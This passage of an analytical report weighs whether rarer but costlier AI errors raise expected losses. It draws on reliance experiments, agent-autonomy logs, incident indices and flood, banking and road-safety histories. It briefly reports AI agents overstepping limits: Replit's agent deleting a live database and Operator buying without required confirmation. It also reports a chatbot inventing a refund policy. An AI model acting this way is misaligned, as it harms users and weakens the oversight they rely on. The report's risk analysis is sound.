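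Fewer visible errors also make people more willing to use a system. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

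This experiment directly supports the causal reading of premise 2, but the response was weak. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the observed rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a gap of $0.20. The actual gap was $0.06. Participants also had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own instructions. Because the reward was fixed, the experiment measured how much people would pay to delegate a small task. It didn't test whether they would delegate a larger one or whether they noticed errors.

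### When the remaining errors are harder to see

The search experiments change how often a target appears but keep the targets the same, whereas a better AI system may eliminate the obvious mistakes and leave the subtle ones. Suppose a system makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones in 10,000 decisions, and a reviewer misses 5% of the obvious errors and 60% of the subtle ones. About 10.5 errors get through. A new version makes only the 10 subtle errors, of which 6 get through. The system now makes 90% fewer errors, but the number that get through has fallen by only 43%, although the reviewer is as attentive as before.

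Automated checkers don't get bored, so their miss rate need not rise just because errors are rare. But they can also miss subtle errors, especially if the checker and the system it checks are built on the same model. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an AI system auditing people's work improves safety even when it is imperfect, because its errors are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. If a person misses 30% of errors and an automated checker independently misses 20%, only 6% get past both. If the person also misses everything the checker misses, 20% get past both. The paper argues for this independence but doesn't measure it, and notes that the benefit disappears when people defer to the machine, as the nurses in Ohio did even when the patient's data contradicted it.

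*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed three experiments run by AI agents with a human colleague. The lead agent caught 41% to 48% of all recorded errors, many of them its own. The human caught 12% of the subordinate agents' errors in two of the experiments and 26% in the other. These percentages exclude errors that nobody found. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. A company that removed the human because the agents caught more errors could therefore lose the person most likely to notice a mistake that all the agents share.

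## What deployment records and incident data show

Unlike participants in an experiment, people who use AI agents at work choose for themselves which actions to allow and how closely to watch them. Usage logs record those choices, and incident databases and court filings record some of the errors that got through.

### What people let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of records. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents using the company's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. The other set comes from sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the records, so the company's model, Claude, labelled them.

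Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of all calls, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. When Claude rated the calls for risk and autonomy, few groups of similar actions scored high on both.

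These figures suggest that people are not yet handing agents many of their most dangerous decisions. But the irreversible 0.8% of actions could still account for half of the expected loss, if errors are equally common in both kinds of action and an irreversible error causes 124 times as much loss as a reversible one. In the earlier example of the deleted database, having no backup made the loss about 90 times as large, so a ratio of that order is plausible for some actions, though not for most emails.

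The share of *tasks* that include an irreversible step could also be much higher than 0.8%. At that rate, a task of 100 calls would contain 0.8 such steps on average. The sample gives most weight to agents that take many small steps, such as repeated file edits, and little to an agent that makes one large payment and stops.

Small labelling errors could also change the 0.8% share of actions labelled irreversible. If Claude wrongly labelled just 0.4% of the reversible actions as irreversible, about half of the actions with that label would actually be reversible. If it missed half of the irreversible actions, the true share would be closer to 1.6%. When Anthropic checked labels by hand, Claude had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. Several of the riskiest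 groups looked like security tests, and the agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit may not have moved any real money.

### How oversight changes with experience

By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

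Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The experienced users' approach can work well for code, which people can test before they release it. It offers less protection against irreversible actions, because interrupting the agent doesn't undo what it has already done.

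The rise in auto-approval with experience fits the causal reading of premise 2, which predicts that people who have seen an agent work well should trust it with more. However, heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Some users may also have changed a default setting simply because it annoyed them. Neither explanation requires users to have noticed errors becoming rarer.

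People also oversee agents less on harder tasks. A human seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The share of calls with no apparent human involvement rises from 13% to 33%. If the humans involved catch every error and nothing else catches any, the probability that an error propagates is about 2.5 times as high on complex tasks. If they catch 80%, it is about 1.5 times as high. Complexity is a poor guide to stakes, however, since transferring a company's entire cash reserve may take a single call.

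Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. This could offset some of the lost oversight if the agent asks when it is about to make a mistake, but Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments.

### Autonomy lags behind capability

People seem to give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, and this finding counts most against the numbered argument. Anthropic calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at nearly five hours, yet the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted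 longer than about 42 minutes.

That comparison is loose because METR measures how long a task would take a person, while the logs record how long the agent worked. An agent may do hours of human work in a few minutes. The evidence from the company's staff is more direct, but it comes from people who build the product and know its weaknesses.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose quickly, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to ordinary work. The median barely changed. If turn length is any guide to stakes, premise 2 may describe the most ambitious users much better than typical ones. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, so habit and product changes probably mattered as well as accuracy.

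Some 60% of business leaders in a survey cited by Trout and colleagues said they had intentionally slowed their adoption of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions.

If stakes keep growing more slowly than errors fall, premise 3 is false and expected loss per decision declines. But a gap between capability and autonomy doesn't show which is growing faster, and it leaves room for stakes to rise quickly later. Suppose a company lets an agent make payments of up to $1,000, although the agent's error rate would justify a limit of $10,000. Over the next year the error rate halves, which raises the justified limit to $20,000 if staff never err, and the company raises its limit to match. Its largest payments are now 20 times as large and errors are half as common, so the expected loss on those payments rises tenfold. The company is better off because it was too cautious before, but all of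 the rise in expected loss comes from closing the gap.

### More tools for acting and paying

Seeing whether people are giving agents more authority requires data over time. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides this by tracking the tools that developers publish for agents. It covers 177,436 tools for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it, or act, for example by editing files or sending money.

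| Measure | Start | February 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% | 2.4 times |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% | 1.2 times |
| Published tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | about 177,000 | 36 times |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 | 34 times |
| Server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million | 175 times |

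The growing share of tools that let agents act is the clearest sign here of wider authority. An agent that can only read data can mislead its user, but it can't delete or pay for anything. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, widen an agent's reach further because their makers can't list every use in advance.

The sharp increase in payment servers mostly reflects the growth of the whole field, since the number of tools of every kind grew about as fast. The number of servers also doesn't measure how much money they handle, because one that pays a few cents for data counts the same as one that trades a company's savings. Stein found a trend towards cryptocurrency payments, which offer fewer ways to reverse a mistake.

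Stein estimated stakes by matching the tools to occupations that American workers had rated by the consequences of their decisions. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with more tools for high-stakes occupations than the general pattern predicted. Elsewhere, tools for high-stakes occupations usually handled the less consequential parts of the job. For example, medical tools processed images but did not authorise prescriptions. The study cites an earlier survey in which 68% of practitioners restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human intervened.

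Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a payment tool installed once may never run or may make a million payments. The data also leave out tools that companies build for themselves. Even so, downloads grew about 175-fold in little over a year, while the share of action tools grew 2.4-fold over a longer period. These figures are stronger evidence of many more agent actions than of much higher stakes per action.

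### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure whether AI failures are becoming rarer, seeking an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They built one index of incidents and one of use, and set both to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: public reports of incidents involving generative AI, OpenAI's content-moderation figures, Anthropic's account bans and abuse reports, and lawsuits. The usage index averages the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent to ChatGPT, the volume of text models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts double.

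By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen to 3.77/19.26, or 19.6% of their 2023 level. If the incidents were comparable and the index accurate, the break-even condition would give two thresholds:

- Loss per unit of use rose only if average severity grew more than 5.1 times in two years, or about 2.3 times a year.
- Total loss rose unless average severity fell to about a quarter of its 2023 level.

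Total loss could rise even as loss per use fell. If average severity doubled over the two years, loss per use would have fallen by 61%, but total loss would have grown 7.5-fold.

The first threshold depends heavily on the choice of data, as other calculations in the same report show.

| Incidents and use compared | Incidents per use in 2025, 2023 = 100% | Growth in severity at which loss per use rises |
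|---|---|---|
| Full indices | 19.6% | 5.1 times |
| Without ChatGPT's weekly users | 11.2% | 8.9 times |
| Without public incident reports | 30.9% | 3.2 times |
| Public incident reports against company spending on models | 8.7% | 11.5 times |
| Lawsuits against company spending on models | 12.1% | 8.3 times |
| OpenAI's moderation figures against ChatGPT messages (2024 = 100%) | 87.5% | 1.1 times |

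When Trout and colleagues removed one or two series at a time, incidents per use fell in 44 of 45 versions, and missing data for 2023 largely explains the exception. The direction of the trend therefore hardly depends on which series are included. But the last row of the table, the only comparison within one company, shows a fall of only an eighth in one year. That company, OpenAI, may have become better at detecting abuse, which would raise its figures even if abuse per message was falling.

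### What the index mixes together

Much of what the incident index counts has little to do with model errors. Companies ban accounts mainly to stop misuse, and a ban may prevent harm. Reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children concern what users tried to do. Some of the lawsuits are about training AI systems on copyrighted material, and in those the system may have made no error. Bans per message could fall because abusers moved elsewhere or because most new users were law-abiding, even if no model became more accurate.

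Mistakes may make up only a small part of publicly recorded incidents, judging roughly from the incident tracker that Giudici and colleagues analysed. Of its 1,498 incidents, 567 (38%) fall under malicious actors and 314 (21%) under system safety, failures and limitations. Some of the 243 incidents of discrimination and toxicity and the 196 of misinformation may also have been mistakes. Even if all of them were, about half of the incidents would belong to other categories.

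Changes in reporting could also distort the trend. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press covers a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, and companies have reason to keep their failures quiet. If the share of incidents reaching these records had halved, the true number of incidents would have grown 7.5-fold, and loss per use would have risen if average severity had grown more than 2.6-fold. If the share had fallen to a fifth, almost all the apparent improvement would disappear. The usage index is also flawed, because reasoning models process far more text for the same answer and Google counts the text that AI processes in ordinary searches.

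An error becomes an incident only if nobody stops it, so even a perfect count of incidents wouldn't measure the error rate. Incidents per use could fall because systems became more accurate, checking improved, or users learned which tasks to avoid. The count also wouldn't measure excess loss, because incident databases don't record what people would have lost by making the same decisions themselves.

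Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer whose staff also built the index. An insurer benefits if customers believe that AI is safe enough to insure and dangerous enough to need insurance. The findings of fewer incidents per use and larger worst losses support both beliefs, which is a reason to check them carefully, but not to dismiss them. Trout and colleagues describe most of these weaknesses themselves and call their conclusion "directional but not definitive".

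### Why raw counts can mislead

Incident counts that don't account for use give the opposite impression. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper takes the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make sure it is safe. But the count grew only 2.4-fold, so incidents per use fell by 87% when measured against the usage index. The count is better evidence about total loss, which would have risen unless the average incident became less than half as severe.

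Incident counts also vary between databases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on contributors and news reports, and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort news articles. The two define incidents slightly differently. The OECD's monitor also groups articles only within a four-day window, so a follow-up story months later can count as a new incident. If severe failures attract coverage for longer, this double counting could make the average incident look more severe than it was.

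*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that researchers need a common classification and reporting system before they can study trends across incidents. To study trends in severity, they would also need an estimate of the loss in each entry.

### Are the worst losses growing?

Trout and colleagues support their claim about worst losses with cases from several years. For 2022 they cite Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy. For 2025 they cite a lawsuit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, over false claims in Google's AI search results that allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. For 2026 they cite a growing number of wrongful-death suits and cases about AI systems practising law without authorisation.

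The series shows that people now blame AI for very large losses, but it is weak evidence of a trend. Nobody searched for the largest loss in each year, and Air Canada's case became famous because it was absurd, not because it was expensive. The later losses are mostly allegations that no court has confirmed. Some wrongful-death suits could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, partly because the defendants are rich. A settlement that grows with the defendant's wealth costs an insurer more, but it doesn't mean that the harm has become worse.

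More incidents would also make the largest loss bigger, even if typical severity stayed the same. With 3.77 times as many incidents and a tail index of 0.7, the largest loss would typically be 6.7 times as large. The price of an air ticket and a loss of tens of millions of dollars differ by far more than that. If those two losses were the largest of their years, which the cases don't establish, something else must have changed.

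Even a real rise in the worst losses might not be enough to raise loss per use. Total losses would have had to grow 19-fold between 2023 and 2025 just to match the growth in use. If ordinary incidents stayed the same size, the increase in their number would have raised total losses 3.77-fold. A few extreme losses would have had to make up the difference, which is about 15 times the total losses of 2023. That is possible if losses are heavy-tailed, but nobody knows what incidents cost in 2023.

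The paper's "most vivid" evidence is that Anthropic's Mythos-class models, with their safeguards off, have found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This shows that misuse of AI could do more damage than before, but it provides little evidence about accidental errors by systems that people use as intended.

Two other findings give better reasons to expect the worst losses from mistakes to grow. The tools that Stein tracked increasingly let agents change things directly, which raises the most damage a single error can do. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models underlie more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could cause the same mistake at thousands of firms. Neither finding measures how often losses come close to the worst case.

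### What the reliability research found

Trout and colleagues also cite the Princeton study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, as evidence that capabilities are improving faster than reliability and safety. The study supports the claim about reliability, but it concludes that "calibration and safety have advanced noticeably". Its overall score excludes safety, so the small gain in that score is not evidence that safety improved only slightly.

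According to the insurance report's summary, the worst incidents appear to be getting more severe "as a result" of reliability lagging behind capability. That doesn't follow, because the most that a single failure can destroy depends on what people have given the agent access to. An inconsistent agent is harder to use safely, but slow improvement in reliability would contribute to larger losses only if people gave agents more authority anyway. The Princeton researchers didn't measure whether people do this, because they tested agents on fixed tasks.

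The study does support a more modest concern, warning that rare but severe violations, such as exposing private data, can do outsized harm. It also distinguishes assistants, whose work a person approves before it takes effect, from agents that act without review. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks might be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Letting that agent act without review would raise expected loss even if the agent itself didn't change.

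### What individual mistakes show

Documented mistakes show how losses happen more clearly than the index does. Air Canada's chatbot could only answer questions, but a false answer cost one customer the difference between a full fare and a reduced one, until a tribunal made the airline pay. Little was at stake in each conversation, but the same wrong answer could have misled every customer who asked, so the total loss depended on how many asked before someone noticed the error.

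Replit's coding agent had much more authority, enough to delete a live database. Stein attributes that kind of damage to the tools agents have, and cites mistakes that exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Neither source gives a dollar figure for the losses. The Princeton researchers describe another case, in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the required user confirmation. The sum may be trivial in such a case, but a missing confirmation would matter just as much for a large payment.

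Premise 2 describes changes like the move from chatbots that answer questions to agents that spend money and edit databases. But the severity of an error doesn't depend only on the system's authority. If Wolf River's allegations are true, the most expensive of these mistakes came from a search feature that could only display text, and to which Wolf River had delegated nothing. The company alleges that customers read the false claims and took their business elsewhere. Losses of this kind grow with the number of people who see and believe an error, so they could increase even if nobody gave AI systems more power to act.

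In a similar example from professional work, a leading law firm admitted to AI-generated errors in a court filing, according to a 2026 news report that Trout and colleagues cite. Lawyers delegated the drafting but remained responsible for checking it, and the errors still reached the court. The harm from such an error depends on who notices it and when. An invented precedent may lead to embarrassment and a fine if an opposing lawyer spots it, but it could decide a case if nobody does.

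### Direct evidence on severity

Self-driving cars have produced a more systematic record. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared the monthly number of incidents involving autonomous vehicles with a total that gave more weight to severe ones. The number showed no clear trend (p = 0.775), while the weighted total rose slightly (p = 0.078). The paper suggests that incidents may be becoming more serious but not more common.

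This pattern fits the numbered argument, but the result misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance and rests on very few serious cases. About 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor, and only three were "substantial", each with a weight of 10. If one of those three had happened a year earlier or been rated lower, the trend could have looked quite different. The paper acknowledges that such data give the test little power. A weight of 10 may also greatly understate how much worse a serious crash is than a scratched bumper.

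Insurance claims would be better evidence, because they record losses in money. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers pool their claims with public incident reports. But more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. An insurer may therefore pay for an agent's mistake under a general policy for professional errors without recording that an AI system made it.

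## What happened in other fields when failures became rarer

Insurance claims rarely identify AI errors, but records of floods, bank failures and road deaths go back many decades. In each field, failures became rarer for long periods while people exposed more property, money or lives to them. These records can show whether losses rose as a result and, if so, what made them stop rising.

### Levees and the buildings behind them

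A levee keeps a river off the land beside it during most floods, but the largest floods can overtop it or break through. The geographer Gilbert White's best-known line, quoted in the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Gilbert F. White, PhD*, is that "floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man". In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), he questioned the American reliance on levees and dams. He worried that people would build on land they believed to be safe, so an eventual flood would do more damage.

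Hydrologists use the term "levee effect" for the way flood protection can attract property to the land it protects, which increases the damage when a flood does occur. Suppose a river floods a village once every ten years and does $10 million of damage each time, or $1 million a year on average. A levee cuts the frequency to once in 200 years, but water that breaks through is deeper and does $20 million of damage. Expected damage falls to $100,000 a year. If the amount of property on the protected land then grows tenfold, expected damage returns to $1 million a year. Property growing at 4.7% a year would reach that level in about 50 years.

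The levee may still have been worthwhile. If the village would have doubled in size even without it, expected damage would have reached $2 million a year, twice as much as with the levee. Economic growth largely determines how much people build, while flood protection influences where they build. Without a levee, some of the houses behind it would have been built on equally exposed land, and others on a hill.

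Researchers led by Nicholas Pinter compared flood damage with and without levees in the Sny Island district, on the Mississippi River in Illinois and Missouri. They modelled floods of the sizes expected every 2, 5, 100 and 400 years, including the effects of levee failures. According to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, the levees prevent about $51 million of damage a year, mostly to farming and some low-lying properties. But up to a third of the homes behind them, and 22% of the commercial buildings, face a higher flood risk than they would without levees, because levee failures are so destructive.

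Suppose a house on slightly higher ground would, without a levee, suffer $20,000 of flood damage once in 50 years, an average of $400 a year. With a levee, it floods only once in 100 years, but the deeper water does $100,000 of damage, an average of $1,000 a year. Floods are half as frequent, but expected damage is two and a half times as high, even with no new buildings.

The Sny Island results therefore show that protection can lower expected damage for a district while raising it for some of the people inside. They don't measure the levee effect, because the researchers compared floods with and without levees, not what people would have built in each case. The $51 million also leaves out some of the harm to neighbours. In the researchers' models, the levees raised floodwaters in the town of Hannibal, Missouri, by as much as 8 feet.

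Socio-hydrological models try to include people's response by simulating floods and settlement together. In a typical model, a town raises its levee after a flood, then people gradually forget the danger during the dry years that follow and build closer to the river until a larger flood comes. Damage can rise in these models after protection improves, but partly because their designers assume that people behave this way. Domeneghetti (2015) found few quantitative assessments of the levee effect, and D'Angelo, Volpi and Fiori (2019), in *A risk-based framework for assessing the levee effect*, warn that the remaining risk from a breach is often difficult to quantify. Common cost–benefit methods assume that future building doesn't depend on protection, which could make levees look better than they are.

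### The volatility paradox in finance

Banks can respond to lower risk by borrowing more. Suppose a bank expects its assets to lose 10% of their value in a bad year, and keeps $20 of its own capital for every $100 of assets. If the expected loss falls to 2%, the bank can cut its capital to $4 and still lose half of it in a bad year, as before. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, has then risen from 5 to 25. An unexpected 5% fall in asset prices would now bankrupt the bank, when before it would have cost a quarter of its capital.

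Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2014), in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, show how the whole financial system can create such a fall. Their model has "experts", who manage productive assets well, and households, who manage them less well and lend to the experts. The process has four steps:

1. Experts build up capital until they can comfortably absorb ordinary losses, then pay out further profits to themselves.
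2. When the economy's underlying risk falls, they feel comfortable with less capital, so they pay out more and their leverage rises.
3. An unusually large loss uses up so much of their capital that they have to sell assets to households, who will pay only a lower price.
4. The lower price reduces the value of the assets the experts still hold, which forces more sales.

The danger in the last two steps depends mainly on how far prices could fall, not on the size of the original loss. Experts and households will also pay less during a crisis because they know that recovery may take a long time. This self-generated risk persists even when underlying risk is very low, which Brunnermeier and Sannikov call the volatility paradox.

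In the main numerical example, a crisis begins when experts have sold some assets to households. The last column shows how often households hold more than half of the assets.

| Underlying risk | Highest self-generated risk | Time in crisis | Time in severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.64% | 14.16% | 6.74% |
| 5% | 6.69% | 6.8% | 2.15% |
| 1% | 6.51% | 3.35% | 0.47% |
| 0.1% | 6.33% | 3.14% | 0.31% |

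The first tenfold fall in underlying risk reduces time in crisis by about three quarters and time in severe crisis by 93%. The highest combined total of the two kinds of risk falls from 16.6% to 7.5%. The next tenfold fall hardly changes the time in crisis, because experts offset nearly all of the improvement by increasing their leverage. The paradox in this example is that safety improvements stop helping, though they don't make matters worse. In a version of the model with more cautious experts, however, the spike in self-generated risk is highest when underlying risk is lowest.

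Brunnermeier and Sannikov also find that tools for sharing risk can destabilise the financial system. If experts can insure one another against their individual losses, each is safer at a given level of debt, so they all borrow more. A loss that affects everyone then does more damage. Higher borrowing costs make the system more stable because they lead experts to borrow less.

### What happened before 2008

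Economists often cite the years before the 2008 financial crisis as an example of this paradox. Around 2005, the United States went more than two years without a bank failure, the longest such period until then in the history of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *FDIC Chair Discusses Three Financial Crises and Lessons for the Future*. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Deposit Insurance for Banks and Credit Unions* lists no failures in 2005 or 2006, three in 2007, 25 in 2008, 140 in 2009 and 157 in 2010.

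During the calm, American household debt rose from 80% of disposable income in 1993 to almost 130% in mid-2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC, 2011). RealClearMarkets' *Wall Street's Debt Problem* (2011) reports that by 2007 the five largest investment banks had leverage of up to 40 to 1 on one of the commission's measures. At that ratio, a 2.5% fall in the value of a bank's assets wipes out its capital.

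Kalemli-Ozcan, Sorensen and Yesiltas (2012), in *Leverage Across Firms, Banks and Countries*, examined accounts from banks and firms in many countries between 2000 and 2009. Leverage rose before the financial crisis at investment banks and very large commercial banks, but not visibly at the typical commercial bank or non-financial firm. They suggest that the excessive risk came more from the quality of banks' assets than from how much they borrowed. A regulator who watched only average leverage would have missed this risk, just as a company can miss a growing danger by watching only an AI system's average error rate.

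The FDIC's history of the 2008 crisis, *Crisis and Response*, gives some support to the idea that calm encouraged risk-taking. It describes financial institutions as complacent after a long period of economic stability, but it also blames low interest rates, weak lending standards, opaque mortgage securities and speculation on rising house prices. Some of these could have caused a crisis without any preceding calm. Research from the Federal Reserve (2018) adds that 2008 is a single observation, and that anyone can find an indicator that would have predicted a known crisis.

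Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested the idea on a much larger sample, covering 60 countries and up to 211 years of stock prices. They compared the dates of banking crises with how far each country's stock market volatility was above or below its long-run trend. Prolonged low volatility predicted crises much better than high volatility, which was at most a weak predictor, and the effect was strongest when markets had been calm for about five years. A measure based on low volatility alone would correctly rank a year in which a crisis began above one in which none did 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

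Credit booms and higher bank leverage also followed calm periods, as the paradox predicts. However, calm was not linked to crises before 1914, when fewer people owned shares, or in a sample of 24 wealthy countries from 1967 to 2006, which contained few crises. Danielsson and colleagues studied whether crises happened, not how much they cost. Their results therefore suggest that calm makes a later failure more likely, which differs from the numbered argument's claim that failures become rarer but more expensive.

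Shibut and de Verges report in *FDIC Resolution Tasks and Approaches* that the FDIC dealt with more than three times as many failed banks in 1980–1994 as in 2008–2013, but that the failed banks' total assets were larger in the later crisis. The average failed bank was therefore more than three times as large, partly because banks had merged. The earlier crisis also lasted two and a half times as long, so the number of failures per year changed much less. The FDIC counts 489 failures in the later crisis, which cost its insurance fund about $73 billion.

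### Road deaths rose for half a century, then fell

Road traffic has the clearest record of the three. The table uses US figures from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900 - 2024* (2026).

| | 1921 | 1972 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 55 billion | 1,260 billion | 3,294 billion |
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 24.08 | 4.41 | 1.19 |
| Total deaths | 13,253 | 55,600 | 39,254 |

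Between 1921 and 1972, US deaths per mile driven fell to less than a fifth of their earlier level, but Americans drove 23 times as many miles, so total deaths more than quadrupled. Miles driven doubled about every 11 years, while the death rate took 21 years to halve, so total deaths had to rise under the break-even condition.

After 1972, miles driven took about 37 years to double and the death rate per mile took about 28 years to halve, so total deaths fell. The death rate was falling more slowly than before, by 2.5% a year instead of 3.3%. Total deaths stopped rising because growth in driving slowed even more, from 6.1% a year to 1.8%. If driving had kept growing at 6.1% a year, deaths would have kept rising, doubling about every 19 years, even though each mile was getting safer.

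These averages include periods when the trend reversed. Between 1961 and 1966, the death rate rose by 12% and total deaths by 40%. Deaths reached a low of 32,479 in 2011, then rose by a third over the next ten years, mostly because deaths per mile driven increased. Since 1976, the official figures have counted only people who died within 30 days of a crash, but the total barely changed that year, so the new definition doesn't explain the long decline.

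The road series tests only part of the numbered argument. Expected deaths per mile fell in both periods, so nothing like premise 3 occurred. Total deaths rose only because people drove more miles, just as total losses could rise for an AI system that people use much more often for the same small decisions. The figures also can't show whether safer roads encouraged driving. Registered vehicles increased elevenfold between 1921 and 1972, while miles per vehicle only doubled, so most of the growth in mileage came from more vehicles. People might have bought them for many reasons besides safety.

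In commercial aviation, safety improved faster than traffic grew over the long run, so deaths fell while people flew far more.

### Why the outcomes differed

The difference is partly due to who bears the losses from a failure. Pinter criticises the levee at Natomas, near Sacramento, because it encouraged building on largely empty land. In his account, developers and the local tax base benefited, while residents, the state and federal taxpayers took on the remaining flood risk. Bank owners lose no more than their investment, like the contractor whose losses stop at its own assets. The FDIC cites estimates that the financial crisis cost the US economy $10 trillion to $14 trillion, far more than the banks' owners could have paid. Drivers have a stronger reason to be careful because they may die in their own crashes, though they also endanger passengers and pedestrians.

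Failures on the road are also mostly separate events, whereas a levee breach can flood every house behind it at once. In finance, assets that normally move independently can fall together when the same troubled institutions have to sell them. Under Brunnermeier and Sannikov's formula, if assets share a risk of 1% and each has 5% risk of its own, the correlation between two assets is about 4% in normal times. When the market itself generates a further 6.51% of shared risk, the correlation rises to 69%. In a crisis, a bank would therefore lose much of the protection it gets from spreading its money across many assets.

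Separate failures are also easier to learn from. If 40,000 road deaths a year occurred independently, the total would typically vary by only about 200 by chance, so officials could detect a modest improvement within a year. By contrast, a levee with a 1 in 50 chance of failing each year has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years without failing. Residents could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude from that record that the levee is much safer than it is.

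Losses can change how people behave. Floods in Dresden did much less damage in 2013 than in 2002, probably because residents had become more aware of the danger and installed water barriers. Danielsson and colleagues found that countries were less likely to have a banking crisis within five years of a previous one. But frequent losses don't guarantee a fast response. Annual road deaths in the United States rose for half a century, even though tens of thousands of people were dying every year.

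AI errors can resemble either kind of failure. A coding agent's scattered mistakes are closer to road crashes, with the company that uses the agent bearing the loss from each one. A fault in a model that thousands of companies rely on is closer to a levee breach, particularly if those companies' customers bear the loss. Developers can sometimes correct a fault in every copy of a model within days, while a city can't quickly move its houses. That advantage disappears if the error takes years to show up or has already done permanent harm.

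### What these histories can show about AI

The road figures show that total losses can keep rising for decades while each use becomes safer, and that the rise can end without faster safety improvements. Trout and colleagues' index of AI incidents shows the same pattern as the earlier road period, over a much shorter time. Between 2023 and 2025, use doubled about every 5.6 months while incidents per use halved about every ten months, so total incidents rose. If incidents per use kept halving at that rate, total incidents would start to fall once use took longer than ten months to double. Total losses could still rise if the average incident became more severe. The road figures can't help predict this because they count every death equally.

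None of the three histories provides growth rates for AI or shows how often safety improvements lead to larger losses. Floods and finance are well known because their safety measures seemed to backfire, while aviation gets less attention as an example. Choosing cases for their outcomes makes the pattern look more common than it is. The cases also support different parts of the argument. Levees are the closest parallel to premise 2, in which safety itself attracts higher stakes, but there is little data on how strong that effect is, while the excellent data on roads provide no evidence of it.

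AI systems also differ from levees in when they improve. Most of the buildings a levee protects usually go up after it does, and the levee doesn't get stronger just because the town grows. An AI system may keep improving after a company delegates a decision to it, so its error rate could fall while the stakes stay the same. The company can also withdraw the system's permissions more easily than a town can abandon its floodplain, unless the company no longer has staff who could take over.

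Pinter recommends levees where they protect people and buildings that are concentrated, valuable and *already there*. The corresponding distinction in delegation is between decisions an AI system takes over from staff and decisions nobody would otherwise have made.
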